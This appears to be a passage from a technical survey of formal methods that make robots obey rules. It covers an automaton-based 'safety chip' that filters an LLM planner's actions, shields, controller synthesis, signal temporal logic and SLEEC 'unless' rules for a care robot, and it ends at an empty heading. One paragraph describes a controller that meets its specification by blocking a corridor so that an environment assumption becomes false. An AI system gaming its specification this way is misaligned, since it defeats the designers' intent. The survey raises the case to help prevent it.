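At 30 seconds the robot may stay, because the ward's rule restricts only entering. At 90 seconds it may enter but doesn't have to, so the automaton keeps the emergency clause as a permission. At 70 seconds the filter enforces a duty to act by removing the only alternative. Arkin's governor couldn't enforce such a duty because it always allowed the null response.

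### The safety chip

In the safety chip, a person writes the constraints in English and a language model translates them one at a time. For "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", the program first replaces the objects with placeholders, which gives "Don't pick up A before putting B in C". The model translates this pattern into

$$\neg\mathit{is\_grabbed}(A)\;U\;\mathit{is\_in}(B,C),$$

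and the program then replaces the placeholders with objects from its vocabulary. In the published illustration, the fish becomes salmon and the fridge becomes a freezer. The formula also uses the strong "until", so a robot that leaves both the fish and the pie alone has broken the rule. Yang and colleagues rely on an expert to catch such errors before the robot uses the formula. They cite evidence that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one.

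When the language model proposes an action, the chip predicts which atoms the action will change and feeds the result to the automaton. The chip rejects the action if the automaton could then no longer reach an accepting state, where the robot has met all its requirements so far. It allows the robot to stop only if the automaton is already in an accepting state. After a rejection, the language model receives an explanation, also written by a language model, and tries again. The automaton alone determines whether an action is allowed.

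The final state must be checked because $\varphi$ might still happen after any finite run, so no such run violates $F\varphi$ for certain. In one demonstration, the robot had to deliver a book under ten constraints, one of which required it to put the mail on the office table at some point after shelving the book. When the planner tried to stop after shelving it, the chip rejected the attempt and the planner added the mail delivery, but a planner that never tried to stop could postpone the mail forever.

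Yang and colleagues tested the chip on 20 household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator, with one to five constraints per task. One set of tests constrained only the order in which the robot visited four rooms. The other also included constraints on objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it. Every condition used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the planner.

| Condition | Rooms: success | Rooms: safety | Objects: success | Objects: safety |
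|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Constraints in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Constraints in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

"Success" means that the robot completed the task, and "safety" means that it broke no constraint. The 100% safety rate is less surprising than it looks, because an automaton built from the same formulas determined which runs counted as safe, and the chip received the location of every object from the simulator. It is more informative that the robot still completed 98% of its tasks and that unchecked translations led to violations in 6% to 16% of runs.

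The next experiment used a real Spot, a four-legged robot, in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. The robot had two tasks, each with up to ten constraints. With the chip and checked formulas, it succeeded in 98% of runs and broke no constraints. With the constraints in the language model's prompt instead, it succeeded just as often, but only 34% of runs were safe, and none were safe with more than five constraints. A third system, in which the language model wrote a program for the robot, was safe in 55% of runs. In three further tests where the constraints made the task impossible, the chip aborted the task, while the other two systems attempted it and broke the constraints.

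These figures are for a language model from 2023, and a current one may well follow ten written constraints more often. The chip's guarantee depends on the quality of the chip's formulas, grounding and predictions, not on the language model. For the robot trial, Yang and colleagues assumed no translation errors or mechanical failures.

### Better translation from English

*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a program that translates instructions into temporal-logic formulas, with a statistical guarantee on its success rate. It builds each formula piece by piece, asking a language model several times for the next piece and using agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. Engineers first run it on instructions whose correct translations they know, then use the results to calculate how much confidence is enough for a chosen success rate, such as 95%. If more than one answer remains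 plausible during a translation, the program asks for help.

The guarantee holds on average over instructions like those in the calibration set, so a translator calibrated on requests to fetch objects has no guarantee for a hospital's privacy policy. It also applies to each instruction separately. If a code has ten rules and errors are independent, a 95% success rate per rule gives about a 60% chance that all ten are translated correctly.

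LIMP, a system in Quartey's thesis, makes errors easier for people to spot by translating an instruction into explicit task constraints and connecting them to objects on a map of the robot's surroundings. Inspecting this interpretation could reveal that LIMP has matched "fridge" to the freezer. A long formula is harder to inspect. In the book demonstration, the rule "you can visit hallway at most three times" became a formula that mentions the hallway 13 times, because LTL has no operator for counting. A nurse who could check the English rule probably couldn't check that formula.

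### The product of automaton and robot model

An automaton represents a rule but not what the robot can physically do. In the run above, the filter removed "wait" with ten seconds left, which was just enough time for the robot to leave. If the robot had been deeper in the room and needed twenty seconds, it would have been late.

A planner can prevent this by combining the automaton with a model of the robot. The model is a graph whose states might be cells on a map and whose edges are actions. Each state of the product is a pair $(s,q)$, where $s$ is a state of the robot and $q$ a state of the automaton. An action $a$ changes both:

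$$(s,q)\xrightarrow{a}(s',q')\quad\text{if}\quad s\xrightarrow{a}s'\ \text{ and }\ q'=\delta(q,L(s')).$$

$L(s')$ is the set of atoms true in the robot's new state, and $\delta$ is the automaton's transition function. The planner marks every pair that violates the rule, then keeps marking pairs from which all actions lead to marked pairs until it finds no more. For the robot deep in the room, it marks the pair with ten seconds left, so the robot has to start leaving with 20 seconds left. The safety chip's published check looks only for a path through the automaton, so it could miss this earlier deadline.

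The product can become very large. Combining a 200-cell ward map with the six-state automaton above gives 1,200 pairs. Ten rules with six states each, on the same map, could give about 12 billion combinations, although the robot may be unable to reach most of them.

### Shields and uncooperative environments

A shield applies the same idea to a learned policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute in advance which actions keep a system safe whatever its environment does next. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions, or it can replace any unsafe action the learner chooses. Either way, it can protect the robot during training, when a policy tries many bad actions. The shield needs a model of how the environment may behave, but the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule.

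Synthesis uses a similar calculation to build the whole controller. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment chooses what patients, visitors and doors do, and the robot chooses its own actions. A controller wins if every run satisfies the formula, whatever the environment does. For the 30-second duty, the environment can always win by pushing the robot into the room and holding the door shut, so the synthesis program reports that no controller exists. The author then has to add an assumption, such as that nobody blocks the door for more than ten seconds.

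The cost depends on the question:

| Problem | Question | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Could any run obey all the rules? | PSPACE-complete |
| Full LTL synthesis | Can a controller obey them whatever the environment does? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) synthesis | The same question, for formulas of a restricted form | Roughly the cube of the number of states in the game |

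Sistla and Clarke showed in 1985 that satisfiability for linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete, as it is for basic modal logic. A satisfiability check can reveal contradictory rules before anyone builds a robot, but passing it only means that the rules can be met if the environment cooperates. Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that full synthesis can take doubly exponential time. If synthesis took exactly $2^{2^n}$ steps for a formula of size $n$, a formula of size 5 would take about four billion steps and one of size 6 about 18 billion billion.

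GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, is the fragment that Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar introduced in 2006 to avoid this cost. Besides starting conditions and rules that link one step to the next, its formulas have the form

$$(GF a_1\land\dots\land GF a_m)\to(GF g_1\land\dots\land GF g_n).$$

The $a$'s are assumptions about the environment and the $g$'s are the robot's goals. $GF$ means "again and again", so the formula requires every goal to keep coming true if every assumption does. The room rule fits this form if the engineer adds a counter for the seconds. However, the number of states can double with each new atom, so its cube can be large.

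A robot can also satisfy its formula by making an assumption false. Suppose it must keep delivering trays as long as the corridor keeps becoming clear. A controller that parks the robot across the corridor makes the assumption false, so the formula no longer requires any deliveries. Whoever writes the specification has to look for such strategies and prohibit them.

### Deadlines and degrees of compliance

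LTL can express a deadline only by counting steps. Signal temporal logic (STL) uses real time and measurements such as distance. If $d$ is the robot's distance outside the threshold in metres, negative when it is inside, then $F_{[0,30]}(d\ge0)$ means that the robot gets out within 30 seconds.

STL also measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. Tumova and colleagues define this number, called robustness, as the measured value for a simple comparison, the maximum over the interval for "eventually" and the minimum for "always". For a wrongful entry at time $t$, the robustness of the duty to leave is

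$$\rho=\max_{t'\in[t,\,t+30]}d(t').$$

If the farthest the robot gets outside by the deadline is 20 centimetres, $\rho$ is 0.2. If the closest it gets to leaving is 20 centimetres inside, $\rho$ is −0.2. A planner can maximise $\rho$ to leave a margin for errors. But $\rho$ depends on a single moment, so a robot that backs out for one second and returns gets the same score as one that stays out. It also ignores lateness, so a robot that leaves one second after the deadline may score the same as one that stays all night. A separate measure, temporal robustness, covers delays.

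Consent has no natural numerical scale, so an engineer has to choose one. Suppose a signal $k$ is 1 with consent and −1 without it, and $d$ is the robot's distance from the room in metres, negative when the robot is inside. The robustness of "always outside or with consent" is then the minimum over time of $\max(d,k)$. Without consent, a robot one metre inside and a robot three metres inside both score −1. If $k$ were 5 or −5 instead, they would score −1 and −3. The arbitrary choice of scale therefore determines whether going deeper into the room counts as worse.

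The extra expressiveness also makes computation harder. Tumova and colleagues note that verification and synthesis are generally decidable for LTL but undecidable for STL. Metric temporal logic (MTL) is a compromise that puts time limits on true-or-false atoms.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*, use a related logic to train robots to meet deadlines. They translate a timed formula into an automaton, combine it with a model of the robot's uncertain movements and let the robot learn by trial and error in the combined model. The robot gets a positive reward only when it meets every time limit. They tested the method only in simulation, in an office and two grid worlds, one of which hid part of the true state from the robot.

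In this method, a missed deadline sends the automaton to a sink, a state it can never leave. A robot still in a patient's room after 31 seconds would then have no reason to go. The method also lets a designer penalize movement, in which case the robot's best policy after a missed deadline might be to stand still beside the bed. A designer could fix this by replacing the sink with a state like Late and rewarding the robot for leaving it.

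### Adding timing rules to a finished program

A hospital may already have a program for its delivery robot and want to add timing rules without rewriting it. *Controller Synthesis for Golog Programs over Finite Domains with Metric Temporal Constraints* (Hofmann and Lakemeyer, 2021) shows how to do this for Golog, a language for describing a robot's tasks at a high level.

In their example, the program tells a robot to drive to an object and pick it up. It contains nothing about the arm, which needs calibration. The engineers describe the arm in a separate timed automaton, a state machine with clocks, and add two constraints:

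$$\begin{aligned}
&G\big(\neg\mathit{Calibrated}\to\neg F_{\le10}\,\mathit{Picking}\big)\\
&G\big(\mathit{Calibrating}\to\mathit{InSpaciousPlace}\big)
\end{aligned}$$

If the arm is uncalibrated, the robot must not pick anything up in the next ten seconds, and it may calibrate the arm only where there is enough space. The robot starts in a spacious place but the object is somewhere cramped, so it has to calibrate before it arrives. The adaptation has these steps:

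1. A program turns the Golog code into a timed automaton and combines it with the automaton for the arm.
2. It splits each action into a start and an end. The robot controls when an action starts, and the environment controls when it ends.
3. It searches for a controller that satisfies the constraints however long the actions take.
4. The controller runs the original actions and inserts the calibration where it fits.

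Hofmann and Lakemeyer prove that the result satisfies every constraint and has the same effects as the original program. It consists of the actions of an ordinary run of the program, with arm actions in between. The proof relies on keeping the two vocabularies separate, so that calibrating the arm can't change any fact the program uses. It also requires a finite set of objects, a program that always ends and complete knowledge of the starting situation. Hofmann and Lakemeyer had not yet implemented the method.

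Hofmann and Schupp's *Controlling Golog Programs against MTL Constraints* (2022) extends Golog with clocks and drops the conversion into a timed automaton. In their example, a camera needs one unit of time to start before the robot can grasp an object. The engineers specify the bad behaviour, grasping while the camera is off, and the method searches for a controller that avoids it. They prove that this problem is also decidable when the set of objects is finite.

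The approach suits ethical rules that add something to a task, but not rules that change its outcome. A ward could require the robot to knock and wait five seconds before entering without changing the delivery program. But if the patient refuses entry, no controller can both respect her answer and preserve the effect "the tray is at her bed", unless the original program already has a branch for a refusal.

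### Whether temporal logic can express norms

Guido Governatori, a researcher in computational law, argues that temporal logic is unsuitable for real norms. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, points out that people can violate an obligation without making the rules inconsistent. They can also compensate for some violations, and the law may then treat the situation as acceptable, though less than ideal. His example is a fictional privacy act based on Australian law:

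1. Collecting personal information is forbidden unless a court order authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected information before accessing it is a defence.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the collection of personal information, but the organisation never had permission for that collection. It has therefore broken the rule that medical information may be collected only if collecting personal information is permitted.

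Governatori translates a prohibition as "always not". Permission is to obligation in deontic logic as "eventually" is to "always" in temporal logic, so he translates "permitted" as "eventually". With a new operator $\otimes$ for compensation, the act becomes:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{N1:}\quad&\neg C\to(\neg A\otimes B) &\qquad \text{N2:}\quad& C\to FA\\
\text{N3:}\quad& G\neg A\to G\neg D &\qquad \text{N4:}\quad& FA\to FD
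\end{aligned}$$

The organisation's run satisfies all four, so the formalisation classifies an illegal act as legal. N1 holds because $B$ follows $A$, and N2 holds because there is no court order. N3 holds because it applies only if $A$ never happens, and $A$ does happen. N4 holds because both $A$ and $D$ happen.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. Permission to collect information doesn't mean that anyone will collect it. They use ordinary LTL to sort runs into three classes:

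| Class | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | $G(C\lor(\neg A\land\neg D))$ |
| Weakly compliant | $F(\neg C\land A)\land G((\neg C\land A)\to FB)\land G(\neg C\to\neg D)$ |
| Violating | $F(\neg C\land(D\lor(A\land\neg FB)))$ |

Every run belongs to exactly one class. The organisation's run is a violation because the organisation collected medical information without a court order. The middle class also covers contrary-to-duty obligations. On the ward, it would contain the runs in which a robot enters wrongly but leaves in time.

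The reply shows that LTL can separate legal from illegal runs in Governatori's own example, which is what a monitor needs. But its formulas contain no permission. Section 3 of the act refers to permission to collect personal information, and Alechina and colleagues replace this with $C$, the only ground for permission in the act. If parliament later allowed collection with the person's consent, someone would have to find and rewrite every formula where $C$ replaces permission. In a language with permissions, one new rule would be enough. Governatori still maintains in the abstract of a later talk (ACSW, *Professor Guido Governatori*) that temporal logic either misses aspects of normative reasoning or conflicts with the expected legal outcomes. An engineer could keep a robot's rules in a language with permissions and exceptions, such as the defeasible deontic logic of a later section, and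 compile them into temporal formulas for the monitor.

### Conflicting norms with weights

When no available run satisfies every rule, the safety chip aborts the task. *A semantic framework for socially adaptive agents* (2015) likewise describes a weak form of compliance in which an agent may stop to avoid breaking a norm. It proves that a stronger form, which applies to runs that never end, is impossible for some combinations of agents and norms. Stopping doesn't prevent a violation when the rules include a duty to act.

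Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz let the robot break the less important norm. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2018), they write each norm as an LTL formula with a weight and model the world as a decision process with uncertain outcomes. The robot can suspend a norm for a time step at a cost that depends on its weight. In simplified form, its planner looks for the policy that minimises

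$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\sum_i w_i\,v_i(t)\Big],$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of norm $i$, and $v_i(t)$ is 1 if the robot suspends that norm at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later violations count for less. Kasenberg and Scheutz demonstrated the method with a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot.

When two norms conflict, the cost rises but the other norms stay in force. The planner also accounts for chance, so it can avoid situations where a conflict is likely.

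As with the penalties in a control law, a long enough delivery delay can outweigh the patient's lack of consent. To rule this out, a designer would have to rank the two norms instead of weighting them.

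## A care robot governed by rules with "unless" clauses

People often rank norms with the word "unless". A care home might tell its staff to open the curtains when a resident asks, unless she is undressed, but to open them anyway if she is very distressed. In 2022, Beverley Townsend and colleagues published a method for writing robot rules in this form. These SLEEC rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. De Sanctis and colleagues built a system that enforces nine SLEEC rules on a humanoid robot while it operates.

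The researchers designed a scenario in which the robot helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. It leads exercise sessions, counts repetitions with its camera and reminds patients to eat. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends the robot their heart rate and glucose trends.

### The rule format

Every SLEEC rule starts with a default, which gives the robot an obligation when some condition holds. Ordered "unless" clauses follow, each with its own condition and usually its own obligation. Here is the rule for training sessions, slightly reworded:

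```
SCOPE   Training time
IF      the patient is not exercising
THEN    show the next exercise AFTER 1 minute
UNLESS  the patient did too few repetitions
        IN WHICH CASE encourage the patient
UNLESS  the robot has already encouraged the patient
        IN WHICH CASE ask on the tablet how to continue
UNLESS  the exercises have caused physical problems
        IN WHICH CASE say that the session is suspended
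        AND alert the nurse
```

`SCOPE` limits a rule to one context, and `AFTER` delays an action. A rule can also set a deadline with `WITHIN` and name a fallback with `OTHERWISE`. At mealtimes, for example, the robot must gently wake a sleeping patient within five minutes or else alert a nurse.

### How the researchers wrote the nine rules

Townsend's method starts from general principles, such as privacy, and a list of what the robot can do. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how to connect the two with a proxy. For instance, a patient's assent can stand in for her autonomy, and a robot can detect assent through speech recognition. The next step is to draft a default rule wherever a capability affects a principle, discuss it with experts, and add "unless" clauses or further rules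 until nobody raises a new concern.

De Sanctis and colleagues note beside each clause which principles it serves and which it sacrifices. For example, waking a patient for lunch supports her diet but somewhat compromises her dignity. These notes don't affect what the robot does, but they let a reviewer see the trade-offs in each clause.

The team individually interviewed four academics who had published research on SLEEC rules, and revised the rules along the way. One academic helped write a new rule about patients who complain of tiredness. The experts disagreed about why the robot should withhold medical data when the patient has not consented. Two thought this protected her autonomy, while another called it a legal requirement. The team adopted the legal explanation in its notes, but the robot withholds the data either way. The team did not interview patients or nurses.

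The review also seems to have missed a mistake. If a patient wants privacy but the training room is too warm, the robot should ask whether it may keep the door open. But the published rule adds that the robot does nothing if it has *not* asked for permission, so, read literally, it can ask only if it has already asked. Two companion rules cover what happens after the patient answers, so the clause was probably meant to stop the robot from asking twice.

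### Two readings of "unless"

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, worked out what these rules mean in logic. They follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who read "P unless Q" as "if not Q, then P". The sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" doesn't mean that she misses it when she is in Rome, because she might join remotely. The words "in which case" supply the missing half. "P unless Q, in which case R" therefore becomes

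$$(\neg Q \to P) \land (Q \to R).$$

With several clauses, Troquard and colleagues nest each one inside the clause before it. If $C_0$ is the default's condition, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the conditions of two "unless" clauses, and each $O_i$ is the matching obligation, the rule becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
C_0 \land \neg C_1 &\to O_0\\
C_0 \land C_1 \land \neg C_2 &\to O_1\\
C_0 \land C_1 \land C_2 &\to O_2.
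\end{aligned}$$

A clause can therefore take effect only if the conditions of all the earlier clauses are true. Calinescu and colleagues describe a closely related rule language in which the outermost clause whose condition is true takes effect instead. In a list like the training rule, this is the last clause whose condition is true. The table shows the result of each reading for a patient who is resting during a training session.

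| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problems? | Nested reading | Last true clause decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next exercise | Next exercise |
| Yes | No | No | Encourage | Encourage |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask on the tablet | Ask on the tablet |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend, alert nurse | Suspend, alert nurse |
| No | No | Yes | Next exercise | Suspend, alert nurse |
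| Yes | No | Yes | Encourage | Suspend, alert nurse |
| No | Yes | No | Next exercise | Ask on the tablet |
| No | Yes | Yes | Next exercise | Suspend, alert nurse |

The readings disagree in half of the cases. Suppose a patient completes every repetition but hurts her knee. Under the nested reading, the robot never checks the clause about physical problems, because the condition of the repetition clause is false. After a minute's rest, it shows her the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues use this reading, although they write that the last clause takes priority over the others. A nurse could easily take that to mean that an injury always stops the session.

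They say the robot checks for physical problems only after trying encouragement so that it doesn't interrupt a session whenever a patient merely lacks motivation. That explains why it would encourage an injured patient who stopped early, but not why it would give more exercise to one who finished. They also say that severe physical problems belong in the robot's main mission logic, outside the SLEEC rules.

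This leaves the rule to handle milder injuries, and it requires the enforcement software and the mission logic to work together, because a task from the enforcement software overrides whatever the robot had planned. If the mission logic plans to pause because the patient is in pain, an order to show the next exercise must not cancel the pause.

The mealtime rule has a similar problem. By default, the robot reminds a patient who isn't ready to eat. The clauses that follow cover patients who are asleep, patients in REM sleep, and patients at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). Under the nested reading, the hypoglycaemia clause applies only to patients in REM sleep, so a patient who is awake and at risk just gets a reminder.

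The other reading, in which the last true clause decides, has problems too. Another rule tells the robot to serve the prescribed meal. If the patient wants something her diet doesn't allow, the robot explains the diet and still serves the prescribed meal, unless she is particularly distressed or her exercise results allow a change, in which case it gives her a different food that the diet permits. Under this reading, a distressed patient who was happy with the prescribed meal would get a different one.

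Rule authors therefore need both exceptions to exceptions and clauses that override everything before them. In the nested format, they could move physical problems from the training rule into a separate rule. But they would also have to restrict the original default to patients without physical problems, or the robot would receive orders to continue and to stop at the same time. The robot arm in the next section has explicitly ranked rules, which avoid this conflict.

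### From a rule to guarded updates

De Sanctis and colleagues compile the rules into an abstract state machine. A state of an ordinary finite state machine is just a label, such as "outside". A state of an abstract state machine holds the values of many variables and functions, and the program changes them through guarded updates of the form "if this condition is true, set these values". In simplified notation, the training rule becomes:

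```
if resting and not tooFew then
    showNextExercise after 1 minute
else if resting and tooFew and not encouraged then
    encourage
else if resting and tooFew and encouraged and not injured then
    askOnTablet
else if resting and tooFew and encouraged and injured then
    suspendSession and alertNurse
```

Here `resting` means it is training time and the patient is not exercising. At most one branch can run at each step. That branch marks one or more of the robot's capabilities as obligatory, and the machine outputs them.

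All the rules run in parallel, so one could trigger an order to open a door while another triggers an order to close it. The engineers forbid this with an invariant, a formula that must be true in every state. They then test the machine on random inputs to look for violations.

Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a particular obligation is coNP-complete, which means every known method can take exponential time. The enforcer avoids this problem because, like Arkin's governor, it only evaluates conditions whose truth values it already has.

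Someone must also turn vague words into conditions. In the published model, a room is "too warm" at 26 °C or above, so at 25.9 °C the robot has no reason to ask about the door. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree, for SLEEC rules. This would avoid the sudden jump at 26 °C, but the rule writers would still have to decide how the degree of warmth affects what the robot does.

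### Monitor, analyse, plan, execute

The enforcement software is separate from the robot's own program and works in a loop:

1. **Monitor:** It reads the robot's sensor data and turns them into conditions, such as "the patient did too few repetitions".
2. **Analyse:** When a condition changes, the state machine determines which rules apply.
3. **Plan:** In the same step, it outputs the obligations, with any delays or deadlines.
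4. **Execute:** The software translates each obligation into tasks and sends them to the robot's behaviour manager, which carries them out.

If a patient stops after eight of ten repetitions, the monitor sets `tooFew` to true, the machine outputs `encourage`, and the robot speaks to her. Unlike Arkin's governor and the shields described earlier, which respond to actions that another program has proposed, this enforcer can start an action itself, so it can carry out duties such as calling a nurse. The robot must reach a stable point in its current task before it changes its behaviour, so that it doesn't, for example, drop a tray when a new order arrives.

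Engineers can upload a revised set of rules while the robot is running. A centre could therefore adapt the rules to one patient's preferences without changing the rest of the software.

### The ethics state space

De Sanctis and colleagues describe the purpose of enforcement in terms of an ethics state space, which includes only the ethically relevant facts about the robot and its surroundings. It has three regions:

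- **Ethics-respectful:** No rule applies, on the assumption that the rules are complete.
- **Ethics-critical:** At least one rule applies. The robot's behaviour may be unacceptable, but some sequence of actions can correct it.
- **Ethics-disregarding:** The robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it has no way back. It can get here if it has no rules, if its rules don't cover the situation, or if it doesn't fulfil its obligations.

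A system is "ethics enforceable" if, after any change of state, some set of obligations, once fulfilled, would return it to the ethics-respectful region.

These definitions don't always match the names. When a patient is ready for lunch, the robot is in the ethics-critical region because the rule about serving meals applies, even though nothing is wrong. The robot's return to the ethics-respectful region may also depend on other people. If the robot shows the next exercise but the patient stays in her chair, the training rule still applies because she isn't exercising. Similarly, alerting the nurse doesn't by itself raise a patient's blood sugar. Proving that a real robot is ethics enforceable would therefore require assumptions about how patients and nurses respond, much as temporal-logic synthesis needs assumptions about who might block a door.

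### Tests in simulation and on a robot

For the main test, a program generated 750 situations by randomly setting the conditions to true or false, along with the obligations the rules prescribe in each. The program ran on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, and simulated what a care robot would perceive. The enforcement software ran on a separate computer connected by Wi-Fi and issued the expected obligations in all 750 situations.

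This is good evidence that the software follows the rules. But as in the safety chip's simulator tests, the same rules determined which answers counted as correct, and perception made no errors. If the enforcer told an injured patient to continue because she had finished her repetitions, the test would count that as correct.

The enforcement loop took 76.1 milliseconds on average and at most 104. A robot walking at one metre per second moves less than eight centimetres in the average time. The state machine took only 1.68 milliseconds, and communication and other processing took most of the rest. A smaller test on a laptop had a reported average of 0.113 milliseconds, but the unit may be a misprint for seconds, since the state machine alone took longer than 0.113 milliseconds in the main test.

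The researchers also generated 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses. The state machine's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. For sets about the size of the care robot's, it averaged 3 milliseconds.

Finally, the team ran the training rule on ARI, a humanoid robot. The robot displayed exercises and, when the rule required, asked on its screen how to continue. The prototype didn't yet implement time constraints, so it couldn't enforce the one-minute rest. De Sanctis and colleagues mention other weaknesses, including reliance on one main hardware setup and on the experts' subjective opinions, and the possibility that the rules miss ethically relevant situations.

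### The room rule with "unless" clauses

A nurse might write the first part of the room rule with one "unless" clause for consent and another for emergencies. In the nested reading, the robot would reach the emergency clause only if the patient had consented, so it would stay outside if she collapsed before anyone asked her. The author has to put both conditions in one clause:

```
SCOPE   Ward deliveries

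RULE    Door
IF      the robot is about to enter a patient's room
THEN    stay outside
UNLESS  (the patient has consented OR there is an emergency)
        IN WHICH CASE do nothing

RULE    Exit
IF      the robot is inside AND it entered wrongly
THEN    leave WITHIN 30 seconds OTHERWISE call a nurse
```

The format has no operator for permission. "Do nothing" has to mean that the enforcer doesn't intervene, which leaves the robot free to enter or wait. If a programmer read it as an order to stand still, the robot could block the doorway during a cardiac arrest.

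Unlike the original governor, the exit rule can make a robot leave. The abstract state machine can store whether the robot entered wrongly, but someone has to write the update that records it. The fallback, `OTHERWISE`, accepts only a single action, so "call a nurse and keep trying to leave" has to be one capability. The enforcer may also reevaluate the rules whenever any condition changes, so the programmer has to make sure that an alarm down the corridor doesn't give the robot another 30 seconds.

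### Checking a set of rules before use

Rules that are each sensible on their own can still conflict. Feng, Townsend and colleagues tested a checking tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, on 233 rules from nine projects, including care robots, a triage system and self-driving cars (*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, 2024). Teams of engineers, lawyers, ethicists and others had written the rules and reviewed them by hand. The table shows how many faults the teams accepted as real, with definitions from a later paper on the tool, *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025).

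| Fault | Meaning | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering the rule always breaks some rule | 0 |
| Situational conflict | Triggering the rule leads to a conflict in some situations | 20 |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule wouldn't allow anything new | 8 |
| Over-restriction | The rules make a desirable behaviour impossible | 2 |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow an undesirable behaviour | 38 |

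The tool translates the rules into first-order logic and uses a solver to check whether certain formulas can all be true together. To test whether a rule is redundant, it combines all the other rules with a violation of that rule. If no situation satisfies them all, the other rules already prevent the violation. To look for a gap, it combines the rules with a "concern", an undesirable behaviour that someone has described. Any solution is an example of the robot following every rule and still doing the undesirable thing.

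The tool analysed each project in less than a minute. The situational conflicts involved only two or three rules and depended on a few of the many facts the system could measure, which explains why people had missed them. The tool can miss some too, because it doesn't look for every type of situational conflict.

Other tools use process algebra, a mathematical notation for systems that exchange events. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into a version of this notation in which an event called "tock" marks each unit of time, and a model checker then compares the rules in pairs. The model checker's results can be hard to read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) presents a program that uses language models to explain them to people without technical training.

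Calinescu and colleagues work through a conflict in the rules of a home-care robot. If someone is lying on the floor, the robot must call emergency support within four minutes. If the person refuses help, it must not call during those four minutes. Another rule requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must then call by the third minute, but it is forbidden to call until after the fourth.

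They resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. The robot can then always call in time for a fire, but after that minute the rules no longer stop it from calling against the person's wishes when there is no fire. A separate exception for smoke would protect both safety and autonomy. Someone who understands the purpose of the ban has to choose how to repair the contradiction that the solver finds.

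The example also includes a rule that is too restrictive. It bans the robot from calling for help without the person's assent, which an unconscious person can't give, so the robot would never call when help was most needed. The revised rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising a reply.

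SLEEC-TK can also compare the rules with a model of the robot's behaviour. In one design, the robot kept fetching ingredients after it detected a fall, and the tool produced a run in which five minutes passed before the robot called for help. Engineers can correct the delay before they build the robot, whereas an enforcer might detect it only after someone has fallen.

### Completeness as an assumption

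De Sanctis and colleagues assume that their rules are complete, and their definition of the ethics-respectful region depends on this assumption. If a visitor films a patient while she exercises, for example, none of the nine rules covers the filming, so the enforcer has nothing to correct unless a rule applies for some other reason. The situation should count as ethics-disregarding because the rules are incomplete, but the enforcer can't distinguish it from one in which everything is fine.

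A solver can prove that a set of rules prevents every concern on a list, but not that the list contains everything that matters. Assuming completeness is risky, because Feng and colleagues' tool found gaps in all nine projects even though each team had already reviewed its rules. The rule writers co-authored the study, but the researchers kept them separate from the tool's developers.

Calinescu and colleagues describe deciding when a set of rules is "sufficient" as an open problem and call for formal criteria for when to stop adding rules. In the care-robot project, the last expert suggested only minor changes, which is some evidence that the rules were stabilizing. But all four experts worked in fields related to computer science, and a nurse might have raised different concerns.

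Some gaps are easy to find. The training rule has only eight cases when the patient is resting, so a nurse could read all of them in a few minutes. She would probably object to the ones in which an injured patient gets another exercise. This method works only for conditions already in the rules. To discover missing conditions, such as a visitor with a camera, the centre would need to involve patients and staff and keep revising the rules as incidents occur.

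## A robot arm whose planner obeys legal rules

In a SLEEC rule, the order of the "unless" clauses determines which one wins. In law, a statute and a later amendment are usually separate texts, and further principles settle which of them prevails. Defeasible deontic logic works in a similar way, with rule writers stating each rule on its own and listing the priorities between rules. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses this logic to constrain the motion planner of a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid. Guido Governatori, a co-author, had previously argued that temporal logic is unsuitable for real norms.

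### A supervisor for Pac-Man

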